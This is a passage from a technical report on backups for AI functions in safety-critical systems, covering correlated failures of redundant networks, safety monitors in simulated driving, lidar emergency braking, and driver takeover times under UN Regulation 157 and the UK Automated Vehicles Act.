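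*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) uses Cassel and colleagues' term for this situation, "incomplete multisensor redundancy". Each sensor supplies a different part of the information the car needs, and none supplies all of it, so the number of sensors is a poor guide to the quality of the backup. A car with six cameras and no laser scanner may be worse prepared for glare than one with two cameras and a scanner. Some functions also have better substitutes than others. The paper cites work by Viana and colleagues in which, after a failure, a vehicle could still estimate its position from other sensors, though less accurately.

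Whether a crude backup is good enough depends partly on how often the system uses it. Suppose a car is 100 times as dangerous per hour on its backup as in normal driving. If it uses the backup for one hour in 10,000, the total risk rises by only about 1 per cent. If it uses the backup for one hour in ten, the total risk is about 11 times as high. A monitor that often switches to the backup on false alarms can therefore make the total risk too high, even if the backup would be acceptable for rare use.

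Partial backups have other limits. According to *Driving Through Uncertainty* (2025), a study of driving with impaired perception, hand-written rules work poorly in rare situations. If a car checks the hard shoulder with its cameras, the stop in the table's second row depends on the perception that has just failed.

### Functions that are older than the AI

Some tasks have a conventional backup because people did them with simpler equipment before anyone automated them further. Insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes is an example. An older insulin pump delivers a steady supply at a rate that the patient and a doctor set in advance, and the patient adds doses at meals. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a controller uses the readings to raise or lower the supply.

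When such a system loses the sensor's signal, it can return to the preset rate. This backup does not need the glucose reading, so it still works without the signal. It would not help if the pump were blocked, because the controller and the backup use the same pump.

The preset rate keeps the patient supplied with insulin but does not respond to changes. If the preset rate is 1 unit an hour and the controller had raised it to 1.5 because the patient was ill, the patient receives half a unit less each hour after the switch, and glucose gradually rises. The patient usually has time to notice the warning and test a drop of blood. The switch is more dangerous if the controller had paused delivery because glucose was falling. Returning to the preset rate would then add insulin at the wrong moment, and the patient might need to act quickly.

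This example is limited evidence about AI because many automated insulin controllers use equations from control engineering rather than machine learning. In those cases, one conventional system backs up another. However, the preset rate would still be available if a maker replaced the equations with a neural network.

The same applies wherever AI fine-tunes a process that already worked. ONR mentions AI that optimises control settings within a preset range. If every combination of settings within the range is safe, a wrong choice wastes energy or reduces output but creates no hazard. When the AI fails, the plant can return to the fixed settings it used before.

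An older method can also rely on a person. With the older pump, the patient counts the carbohydrates in each meal and decides on the extra dose, so the preset rate replaces only the part of the controller's work that never needed those decisions. In driving, the older method is for a driver to watch for pedestrians through the windscreen. A car designed without a steering wheel no longer has that method as a backup, just as the warehouse no longer has its barcodes.

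### A test for available backups

To find out whether an AI function has a conventional backup, a reader can work through four steps:

1. List what the system must still do after the function fails, and for how long. Keep the full task separate from the minimum needed to reach a safe state.
2. For each item, look for a direct measurement, a fixed setting or a hand-written rule that could do it without a learned component. A useful check is whether an engineer could state the correct output for every relevant input.
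3. Consider what could make the AI fail, such as glare, rain, a power cut or an outdated map, and check whether the same event would also disable the alternative.
4. Check that the alternative is installed and maintained, and that it can take over early enough. The Simplex architecture makes this last check continuously during operation.

A function has a complete conventional backup if an alternative passes every step for the full task. The backup is partial if the alternative passes only for the safe state or for some of the work. If no alternative passes even for the safe state, the function has no conventional backup. The result applies to a particular system, since two cars that use the same network may carry different sensors.

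| AI function | Conventional alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a drone how to avoid another aircraft | A complete lookup table | Whole task, if the drone carries the full table |
| Estimating the distance to the car ahead from camera images | Radar | Whole task, if the car has radar that is accurate enough |
| Adjusting insulin to changing glucose | A preset rate | Part of the task, with the patient doing the rest |
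| Recognising pedestrians in camera images | A laser scanner that detects obstacles | Part of the task, usually enough to stop |
| Reading a traffic light | A map that marks where the light is | Part of the task, enough to stop at the line but not to know when to go |
| Judging whether an unfamiliar mark on a medical scan is a tumour | None | No backup, so a doctor must read the scan |

The last row shows why having no backup is not always dangerous. If the program withholds its answer, the patient is no worse off than before, provided a doctor reads the scan soon enough. Withholding an answer is not safe in a car at speed, because the car keeps moving while no one decides what it should do.

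Changing the surroundings can also make a conventional backup possible. If traffic lights sent their colour by radio, a simple receiver would be a complete backup for the AI that reads them, at any junction with a working transmitter. The receiver would not help the car recognise a pedestrian crossing against the light.

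## Second AI systems and partial backups

If no conventional system can take over an AI function, a second AI system might be able to. Copies of the same network fail together, but a second network can differ from the first in its design, its training data or its sensor. How much protection this gives depends on how often both networks fail in the same situation.

### How shared failures weaken a pair

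Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands (occasions on which the system needs the function) fail together only once in a million if their failures are independent. Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables the other channel too. If p is the probability that one channel fails, the probability that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If a tenth of failures are shared, the probability that both channels fail is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. That is about 100 times what it would be if the channels were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

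| Share of failures in common | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 per cent | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 per cent | About 1 in 2,000 |

After a correct alarm, the first channel has already failed, so the remaining risk is that the second has failed too. The chance of that is 0.1 per cent if the channels are independent and about 10 per cent if they share a tenth of their failures. Making both channels more reliable doesn't change the 10 per cent figure much unless it also reduces the fraction of failures they share.

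### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs developed separately fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities, working without communicating, write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Most of the shared failures came from a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

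Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write software from written instructions. They used 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the remaining 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each. Those groups therefore did no better, on average, than a single program.

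In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain there would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of that gain.

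Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. These figures do not apply to perception networks, because they have no such specification. However, some images are harder than others, which can also lead to shared failures. Suppose 1 per cent of images are hard, and each of two networks misreads a tenth of the hard ones at random and none of the easy ones. Each network then fails on one image in 1,000, and both fail on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), so each network shares a tenth of its failures with the other.

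### Shared errors in perception

Image classifiers with different designs share fewer errors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of classifier on the same 2,000 small photographs and compared their mistakes on 500 others. The errors of two convolutional networks, a type widely used for images, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of the other classifiers. The models were small and not tuned for accuracy, so the correlations may differ for the networks in a car.

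Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to driving, reported in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran two neural networks on the same recorded street scenes, one using only cameras and the other only a laser scanner (lidar), and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The "expected" column in the table multiplies the two miss rates, which gives the share of objects both networks would miss if their misses were independent.

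| Distance from the car | Camera network misses | Lidar network misses | Both miss, expected | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Distance explains some of the overlap, because both networks miss distant objects more often. But even within each distance band, there are more shared misses than expected. One likely reason is that a parked van hides whatever is behind it from both sensors.

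The second network is still useful. Within 10 metres, the lidar network found about 72 per cent of the objects that the camera network missed. How much it helps also depends on the type of object. Among traffic cones, 16.8 per cent were found only by the camera network, compared with 2.9 per cent of trucks. The lidar network found fewer than half of the cones, so lidar alone would be a poor backup for recognising a lane closed by cones.

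These figures are not the rates at which self-driving cars overlook road users. The researchers counted an object as missed if a network placed it too inaccurately, but a car could still brake for an object in slightly the wrong place. A car can also combine successive images.

The data do not separate the results by weather or lighting, so a second sensor may do better in glare than the table suggests. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of sunlight that blinds a camera while radar still measures distance, and considers the assumption of independence reasonable in such cases. The assumption can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the car combines them, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor.

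### How a safer controller can make a vehicle less safe

Improving the main AI can make its safety monitor less effective. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli showed this in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They trained a neural network to drive and saved five versions at successive stages of training. A separate monitor used lidar and hand-written software to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking.

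The researchers tested each version on 2,400 simulated trips, first without the monitor and then with it. They called the share of crashes that the monitor prevented its coverage. The largest reversal came when they doubled the number of other vehicles:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 1,000 km without the monitor | 690 | 510 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 75% | 60% |
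| Crashes per 1,000 km with the monitor | About 173 | 204 |

On its own, the fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18 per cent more often.

The vehicle's crash rate is r(1 − c), where r is the crash rate without the monitor and c is the coverage, or the share of those crashes that the monitor prevents. The extra training reduced r to 0.74 of its earlier value, but the share of crashes that the monitor could not prevent rose from 25 to 40 per cent. The vehicle's crash rate therefore rose by about 18 per cent (0.74 × 1.6 ≈ 1.18).

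If the extra training had only removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, coverage would have fallen but the vehicle's safety would not have changed. The rise from 173 to 204 means that the fifth version also caused more crashes that the monitor could not prevent. This could happen if a network learned to avoid most obstacles but also drove faster, which would leave the monitor less room to brake.

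Without the monitor, even the best version of the simulated car crashed about once every two to three kilometres, far more often than real cars do. The monitor also could not cause a crash, because the researchers let it brake only in the last two seconds before a collision they had already recorded. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that such a reversal is possible and make no claim about how common it is.

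The experiment is still evidence against measuring the monitor's coverage once and using that figure to calculate the safety of every later version of the AI. Averaged over all four traffic conditions, this method would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version with the monitor, but the measured rate was 0.174. Engineers therefore need to test the AI and its monitor together after each update. They need to do the same with a second network used as a backup, because an update that corrects the main network's mistakes on easy images will leave failures mostly on hard images, where the second network is also more likely to fail.

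### What partial backups can replace

A partial backup can be much simpler than a second AI.

| Partial backup | What it can replace | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| A radar or lidar check that brakes for any obstacle | Detection of something in the car's path | Recognition of the object, reading of lights and signs, or a plan for driving around it |
| Lower speed | Some of the lost warning distance and reaction time | Missing information, such as the colour of a traffic light |
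| A spare sensor of the same kind | A broken or dirty sensor | Correct interpretation of a clear image |
| A sensor of a different kind | Some lost measurements, such as distance when glare blinds a camera | Details that only the first sensor records, such as colour |
| Repair of the input | Some of the lost image quality | An object that left no trace in the image, or one the network never learned to recognise |

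### Braking for obstacles that the AI has missed

To avoid needless stops, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, propose a design that brakes only when the AI has missed an obstacle in the car's way. It works in four steps:

1. A learned system detects objects, plans a path and drives. The researchers used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.
2. A hand-written program groups lidar reflections into obstacles without identifying them.
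3. A second hand-written program checks whether the AI has detected each of these obstacles. If the AI has missed one, the program calculates whether the car could hit it before stopping.
4. If a collision is possible, the car makes an emergency stop. Otherwise the program reports the missed obstacle to the AI and the car drives on.

The advantage over a second network is that engineers can calculate when the lidar program is certain to detect an obstacle. The scanner's beams spread apart with distance, so a low obstacle may fall between them. With the scanner in the simulation, the program always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x, both in metres, if

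y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034.

The obstacle must also be wide enough to reflect the beams, and the air must be clear. If D is the guaranteed detection distance less a small safety margin, a is the braking deceleration and L is the delay before braking, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Bansal and colleagues used a margin of 0.1 metres, a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds. For the back of a saloon car, which they took to be 0.75 metres high, the limit is 17.7 metres per second. The same formulas give limits for other obstacles:

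| Obstacle and assumed height | Guaranteed detection distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Person lying on the road, 0.3 m | 9 m | 41 km/h |
| Back of a saloon car, 0.75 m | 21 m | 64 km/h |
| Standing adult, 1.7 m | 47 m | 95 km/h |
| Lorry, 4 m | 100 m, the scanner's maximum range | 139 km/h |

At 108 km/h, this check would protect the car from a lorry in the glare but might detect a broken-down saloon too late. A scanner with more closely spaced beams would raise the limits for low obstacles.

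The researchers simulated a car driving towards a stationary vehicle from various distances and at various speeds, and made the design treat the vehicle as an obstacle the AI had missed. Below 17.7 metres per second, the outcomes matched those of a car that began emergency braking at the start of the run. Above that speed, the car sometimes stopped in time, but the guarantee no longer applied. The slowest measured computing times added up to about 0.05 seconds, not the assumed 0.01, but this delay would lower the speed limit for the guarantee by only about 0.3 metres per second.

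The design does not correct bad decisions, so the safety programs do not intervene if the AI has detected the obstacle but steers towards it. Bansal and colleagues explain this choice with the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. Hitting the deer may be safer than hitting another vehicle, and the lidar program cannot compare the two. After an emergency stop, the car still needs a working AI to continue the trip.

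### Driving more slowly

Lower speed can compensate for a shorter detection range. Fog shortens lidar's range by absorbing and scattering its light. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a car using their obstacle check should cut its top speed to about a third of the clear-weather limit in haze and a tenth in dense fog. For the saloon car in the table, the limit in dense fog would be about 6 km/h. That might be acceptable in a car park, but on a motorway the car could be hit from behind. Fog can also produce false reflections that trigger needless stops.

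A car that slows down still lacks the missing information, so it needs another way to carry out the rest of the task. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a backup for a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follows one with a human driver. A neural network in the following vehicle reads speed-limit signs. If a monitor detects that the images differ too much from the training data, the vehicle switches to a reduced form of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead.

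The researchers demonstrated the idea only in simulation. Cruise control does not read signs. A car following another may be able to do without them because the driver in front can still see the speed limit, but a car travelling alone would not have that help.

### Repairing the input

Repair aims to keep the original network working instead of replacing it. In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) argue that systems should attempt repair more often, because a network that only withholds its answer leaves the machine without a decision when nobody is there to help. Their example is SuperStAR, a method for restoring images altered by weather or other disturbances.

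SuperStAR has a set of image-processing tools, such as noise removal and spreading out brightness values to increase contrast. It measures how much a set of new images differs from a set of normal ones, applies a tool and measures again. A program trained by reinforcement learning chooses the sequence of tools that should bring the two sets closest together. The main network needs no retraining, and SuperStAR can choose the tools without using it.

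In tests on image classifiers, the method restored only part of the lost accuracy. Because it compares sets of images, it is probably better suited to haze that lasts for several minutes than to a sudden flash of sunlight. Even an image that resembles the training data can lead to a wrong answer. If glare has turned every pixel of a lorry white, increasing the contrast will not make it visible again. A car that relies on repair therefore needs an independent check for obstacles.

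### Commercial designs that pair AI with rules

Nvidia and Mobileye, which supply driving technology to carmakers, both describe production designs that pair a learned driving system with a rule-based one. Mobileye has published its rules under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules define, for example, the minimum distance a car must keep from the vehicle ahead, given the speeds of both. Such rules can block a dangerous manoeuvre from the AI. But they rely on the perception system for positions and speeds, so they cannot protect the car from a lorry that the perception system has missed.

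The companies have described how the designs are meant to work, but their descriptions are not independent evidence of how well the designs work. To judge that, outside researchers would need to know how often the learned and rule-based systems fail in the same situation, as well as the crash rate of the complete vehicle, measured again after each major update to the AI.

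## Handing control to a person, and how long it takes

When neither a conventional system nor a second AI can take over an AI function, a person usually has to. In a car, the system issues a transition demand. Takeover time is the time from this demand to the driver's first effective action on the steering wheel or pedals.

### Why people are the usual backup

A person can often do the whole task. A licensed driver can read traffic lights, follow a police officer's hand signals and finish the trip, whereas a laser scanner can do little more than help the car stop. People also learn to see differently from neural networks, so they do not share many of the networks' weaknesses. For example, a pedestrian in a winter coat may confuse a network trained on summer images, but not a driver. A driver who is watching the road is therefore close to an independent backup when the AI fails because of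 a gap in its training data.

Poor visibility affects both the AI and the driver. Ferreira and colleagues note that weather and lighting make machine perception worse, citing companies' disengagement reports, which record when test cars stopped driving themselves. Low sun that blinds the camera also shines in the driver's eyes. The driver can lower the visor or notice other cars braking, so may still see more than the AI detects, but less than on a clear day.

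Suppose a driver misses one hazard in 1,000 with a clear view and one in 20 in strong glare. If half of the hazards the AI misses occur in strong glare and the rest with a clear view, the driver will miss about one in 40 of them. An analysis that used only the driver's clear-view miss rate would underestimate this risk by a factor of about 25.

In fog, the driver may also take over a car that is going too fast for a person to drive safely. A car with radar might travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a person can see only 60 metres ahead. If the radar fails and the driver takes over at that speed, the car needs 75 metres to stop, even if the driver brakes instantly. The car should therefore slow down before it hands over control.

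A human backup can fail along with the AI. Tesla's system requires the driver to keep watching the road, but drivers also failed to prevent the collision in the nine poor-visibility incidents that the American regulator examined. We cannot tell from these incidents how often drivers intervened in time, or how much glare, inattention and late warnings each contributed.

Relying on people is also convenient. The driver is already in the car, and a hospital already employs doctors, so the maker of an AI system gets a backup without having to build one. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products suggests handing control to the user or to support staff when the AI is too uncertain to act. But a person who is present may not be ready to take over, and a driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat.

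The law has also long assumed that every car has a driver who can control it. This was reasonable when the driver did all the steering and braking. But a legal duty to intervene does not give people more time to do so, and engineers' safety analyses have the same problem.

### How safety analysis counts on the driver

Under ISO 26262, the car-safety standard, engineers rate each hazard in three ways. Severity is how badly it could injure people, and exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm. Controllability is how likely the driver or others involved are to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

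A hazard receives the controllability rating C1 if at least 99 per cent of drivers could normally avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90 per cent could, and C3 if fewer could. The ratings for severity, exposure and controllability together determine how rigorously engineers must develop the system, from grade A to grade D, the strictest. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, C3 leads to grade D, C2 to grade C and C1 to grade B. Relying on the driver can therefore lower the requirement by two grades.

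Suppose a fault makes a car drift sideways at half a metre per second. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it reaches the line after 1.7 seconds. A driver who is already steering would probably feel the drift and correct it before then, so the hazard might receive a C1 rating. But if the driver is reading a message and takes 2.7 seconds to respond, the car will already be half a metre into the next lane. If nothing except the driver can correct the drift, the same fault warrants a C3 rating.

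A maker that lets drivers look away from the road must therefore revise these ratings. If it keeps the old ones, it may develop the automated system to a lower standard by relying on a driver who can no longer take over in time.

### Who is the backup at each level

SAE's levels of driving automation differ in who must deal with a failure:

| Level | What the person must do | Who is the backup |
|---|---|---|
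| 2 | Watch the road while the car steers and controls its speed | The driver, immediately |
| 3 | Be ready to take over when the car asks | The car at first, then the driver once they have taken over |
| 4 | Nothing, within the conditions the system was designed for | The car |

Level 2 systems only assist the driver. Under the UN rules for driver-assistance systems (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), the driver remains responsible because the system does not take over the whole driving task.

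At level 3, the driver is allowed to stop watching the road, so the car has to handle a failure itself until the driver is ready to take over. This requires some fail-operational equipment.

### The steps of a handover

In the example of the lorry hidden by glare, a complete handover would have seven steps:

1. **Alarm.** The monitor detects the problem, and the car issues a transition demand by sound, vibration or a message on a display.
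2. **Noticing.** The driver becomes aware of the demand.
3. **Looking.** The driver looks up from a book or a screen to the road.
4. **Understanding.** The driver finds the lorry and works out how fast the car is approaching it.
5. **Deciding.** The driver chooses whether to brake or change lanes, which may require a look in the mirrors.
6. **Acting.** The driver's hands and feet reach the controls and begin to move them.
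7. **Stabilising.** The driver brings the car to a safe speed and position and can keep it there.

Some steps in taking over overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the hazard. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the demand to take over.

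Each step of a handover can fail separately. Microsoft's list of common problems includes signals that are unclear, hard to notice or too late, and users who do not know how to take over or what to do once they have. A louder alarm would help users notice the signal, but it would not help them decide how to respond. For example, a driver who hears a chime and sees only glare may not know to brake.

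### First touch and adequate control

Most experiments measure the takeover time up to the sixth step. A common criterion is turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. Other researchers count any input to the wheel or pedals, so results based on the two criteria are not strictly comparable.

A driver can meet any of these criteria without having adequate control. Pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down would not stop the car before it reached the lorry. A driver might also turn the wheel sharply and enter an occupied lane. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard. A short takeover time may therefore indicate an emergency rather than a successful handover.

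To judge the quality of a takeover, researchers also need to measure what the car does afterwards, such as how close it comes to a collision and how sharply it brakes or swerves. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing these data for each event, along with the individual takeover times. They found that alarms indicating the direction of the hazard did not shorten the average takeover time. Such alarms could still be useful if they help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

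### What 129 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The researchers analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across all the studies, and fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of information. The comparisons within studies are the best evidence of cause and effect because the other conditions stayed the same:

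| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the system reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Driver uses a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic is present | +0.49 s* |
| Driver does a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the demand* | −0.54 s |
| Car issues a demand instead of leaving the driver to notice the problem | −0.58 s |
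| Driver takes over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Demand uses sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal* | −1.41 s |

The results marked with an asterisk come from five or fewer studies.

The statistical model predicts an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds in its standard case, where the situation is urgent, the demand is audible and the driver is doing a visual task without holding a device. Holding a device raises this to 2.71 seconds, and having to consider other road users raises it to 2.58 seconds. The model multiplies these effects, so a driver facing both would take about 3.25 seconds. The car in the earlier example had only 0.8 seconds to detect the obstacle and start braking.

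Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, although six of the studies compared groups with very different average ages, such as 23 and 67. Older drivers may react more slowly but compensate by being more cautious or less absorbed in other activities. The researchers recommend more studies of drivers over 80.

Nearly all of the 129 studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. Simulator results may be better at showing which conditions slow people down than at predicting exact times on the road. Participants know they cannot be hurt, so they may respond less urgently than they would in traffic, but they may also expect something to happen because they are in an experiment.

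Practice probably makes the results too optimistic. In 92 of the studies, the same people took part under more than one condition, and drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. On the road, a driver may go months before the first real emergency.

### Handovers without time pressure

The largest increase in the table occurred when drivers had more time to take over. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they choose to respond. A driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel, so a slow takeover can be a careful one.

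Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers without an emergency or time pressure. In a simulator, 26 people drove with an automated system switched on. They either monitored the system or read a newspaper, and they gave up or resumed control when the car prompted them.

Drivers aged between 20 and 52 took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of a simulated car travelling at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h), according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, the car covered about 60 metres before the quickest driver took over and about 800 metres before the slowest did. Drivers took longer, and their times varied more, when they were occupied with another task.

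For urgent handovers, Eriksson and Stanton relied on a review of 25 earlier studies. The most common warning times were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. The average takeover time rose from 1.14 seconds with 3 seconds' warning to 3.04 seconds with 7 seconds' warning. Across all the studies they reviewed, the average was 2.96 seconds.

The difference between these averages and the 25.7-second maximum reflects more than urgency. The urgent handovers came from many experiments with different drivers, tasks and simulators, and the maximum is one driver's time, not an average. That driver might have responded much faster in an emergency. But the experiment shows that designers cannot assume a driver will hurry when a request to take control does not seem urgent.

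Eriksson and Stanton conclude that designers should consider the full range of drivers' responses, not just the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). A warning time equal to the average would be too short for many drivers.

### The slowest drivers

Suppose drivers take an average of 3 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses, which a log-normal distribution can represent. With these invented figures, half the drivers would take over within about 2.7 seconds, but one in 100 would take longer than 8 seconds, and about one in 370 would take longer than 10.

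If a fleet of cars issued 10,000 such demands a day, about 27 drivers would still not have responded after 10 seconds. A company could therefore have a short average takeover time and still need its cars to deal with unresponsive drivers every day.

In real driving, the slowest responses may be worse than the experiments suggest. The average takeover times left out drivers who did not respond at all, and experiments rarely include people who have fallen asleep or become ill at the wheel. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in groups with longer averages, so the average gives some information about slow responses. But they say their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe or how likely a crash is.

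### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 gives the driver of a car with automated lane-keeping at least 10 seconds to respond to a transition demand. The UK Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that the car must give clear visual and audible warnings during this time. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop.

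The regulation is also meant to shorten the noticing and looking steps. Drivers may use the car's built-in displays for other activities while the system is on, but the displays must stop showing anything related to those activities as soon as the car issues a transition demand, according to a copy of the regulation on MarkLines. This would interrupt a driver watching a film on the dashboard, but the rule doesn't cover activities away from the displays, such as reading a newspaper.

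Ten seconds is much longer than most average takeover times. Walch and colleagues surveyed 17 studies and also considered 10 seconds adequate, according to Zhang and colleagues. Radlmayr and Bengler's review found that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds. But the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have missed the 10-second limit by more than 15 seconds, and the car would have begun to stop.

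The rule works only because the car has to keep driving safely while it waits for the driver. United Nations (2020) treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation, which has been in force since 22 January 2021. It originally applied at speeds of up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). The driver still has 10 seconds to take over, but at the maximum speed the car must now drive itself safely for 361 metres in that time, up from 167 metres.

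By contrast, the draft of the UN's global rules for automated driving systems set no minimum transition period, according to the Department for Transport's document. Manufacturers would instead justify the length they chose in their safety case. The UN adopted the rules in June 2026, and they should take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

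A fixed minimum handover time is easy for drivers to understand and for regulators to test. The draft's approach allows a longer period for a driver reading a newspaper, or a different one for a planned motorway exit. However, it requires manufacturers to have good evidence about slow and unresponsive drivers, and published averages cannot provide it.

### Transition demands in the United Kingdom

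The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the legal role of "user-in-charge" in Great Britain for a person who is in the car and in a position to control it while an automated system drives. The user-in-charge must be licensed, sober and awake, and stay in the driving seat, but does not have to watch the road. They may use a built-in screen but not a mobile phone. This distinction fits the evidence that handheld devices delay takeovers much more than visual tasks that leave the hands free.

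Section 7 of the Act, *Transition demands* (2024), tells the government to set requirements that achieve five things, as far as is reasonably practicable:

- Anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities.
- The transition period is long enough for the person to prepare and take control.
- The car continues to drive itself safely and legally during this period.
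- The car alerts the person again when the period ends.
- The car deals safely with the situation if the person has not taken control.

The Act does not specify how long the transition period lasts, but its length also affects who is criminally responsible. While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge generally has immunity from offences that arise from the way it drives. This immunity ends when the transition period ends, even if the person has not touched the controls. If the period were 10 seconds and drivers responded as in the invented example, about one in 370 would lose their immunity before they took over.

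The Act protects people from unfair liability in two cases. If the person fails to respond and the car then breaches the requirement to deal safely with the situation, they keep their immunity for an offence that results from the breach. The Act also protects someone who takes over just before an offence that the car's earlier driving has made unavoidable, provided they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver would. A driver who receives control too late to avoid the lorry might therefore escape criminal liability, but the collision would still happen.

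The rules on handover are not yet complete. In December 2025 the Department for Transport asked whether the law should set a minimum transition period, and whether arrangements should vary by situation or driver. It also asked for evidence of how well drivers can resume control after disengaging from driving. Its 2026 consultation on draft safety principles, *Automated Vehicles*, leaves handover to other parts of the regulations.

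The government planned to consult further on the wider rules in the second half of 2026, according to TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched*. The law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Until the government settles the detailed requirements, the Act describes what a safe handover must achieve but not how many seconds it should take.

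### When to ask a person first

A handover can be the first response to a failure if the system can continue safely for as long as a slow person needs to take over, and can reach a safe state if nobody responds. The available time must also cover the person's manoeuvre, because a driver who takes control one second before reaching an obstacle has completed the handover but cannot prevent the collision.

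For an obstacle in the road, a car travelling at speed v needs a warning distance of

vt + v²/2a,

where t is the takeover time and a is the braking deceleration. At 30 metres per second, with braking at 6 metres per second squared, this gives:

| Takeover time | Warning distance needed |
|---|---|
| 2.72 s, the average across the experiments | 157 m |
| 8 s, the slowest one in 100 in the invented example | 315 m |
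| 10 s, the minimum under Regulation 157 | 375 m |
| 25.7 s, the slowest driver without time pressure | 846 m |

Even the first distance is longer than the 100-metre range of the laser scanner in the earlier obstacle-detection design. The car must therefore brake for the lorry on its own and involve the driver afterwards. Better sensors and messages from vehicles farther ahead could both give more warning. Zhang and colleagues recommend both because they expect new kinds of alarm to shorten takeover times only slightly.

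Handover works better when the car identifies a problem well in advance. A map can show that the motorway ends in 3 kilometres, which leaves 100 seconds at 30 metres per second. The car can also alert the driver to take over after one sensor fails, if the others can still guide it safely for long enough. In both cases, the car must still have enough distance to stop if the driver does not respond.

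An aircraft's automation can hand control to the pilots during steady flight at high altitude, when they usually have time to understand the problem. Close to the ground, a handover may come too late, so the F-16's ground-collision system pulls up without waiting for the pilot.

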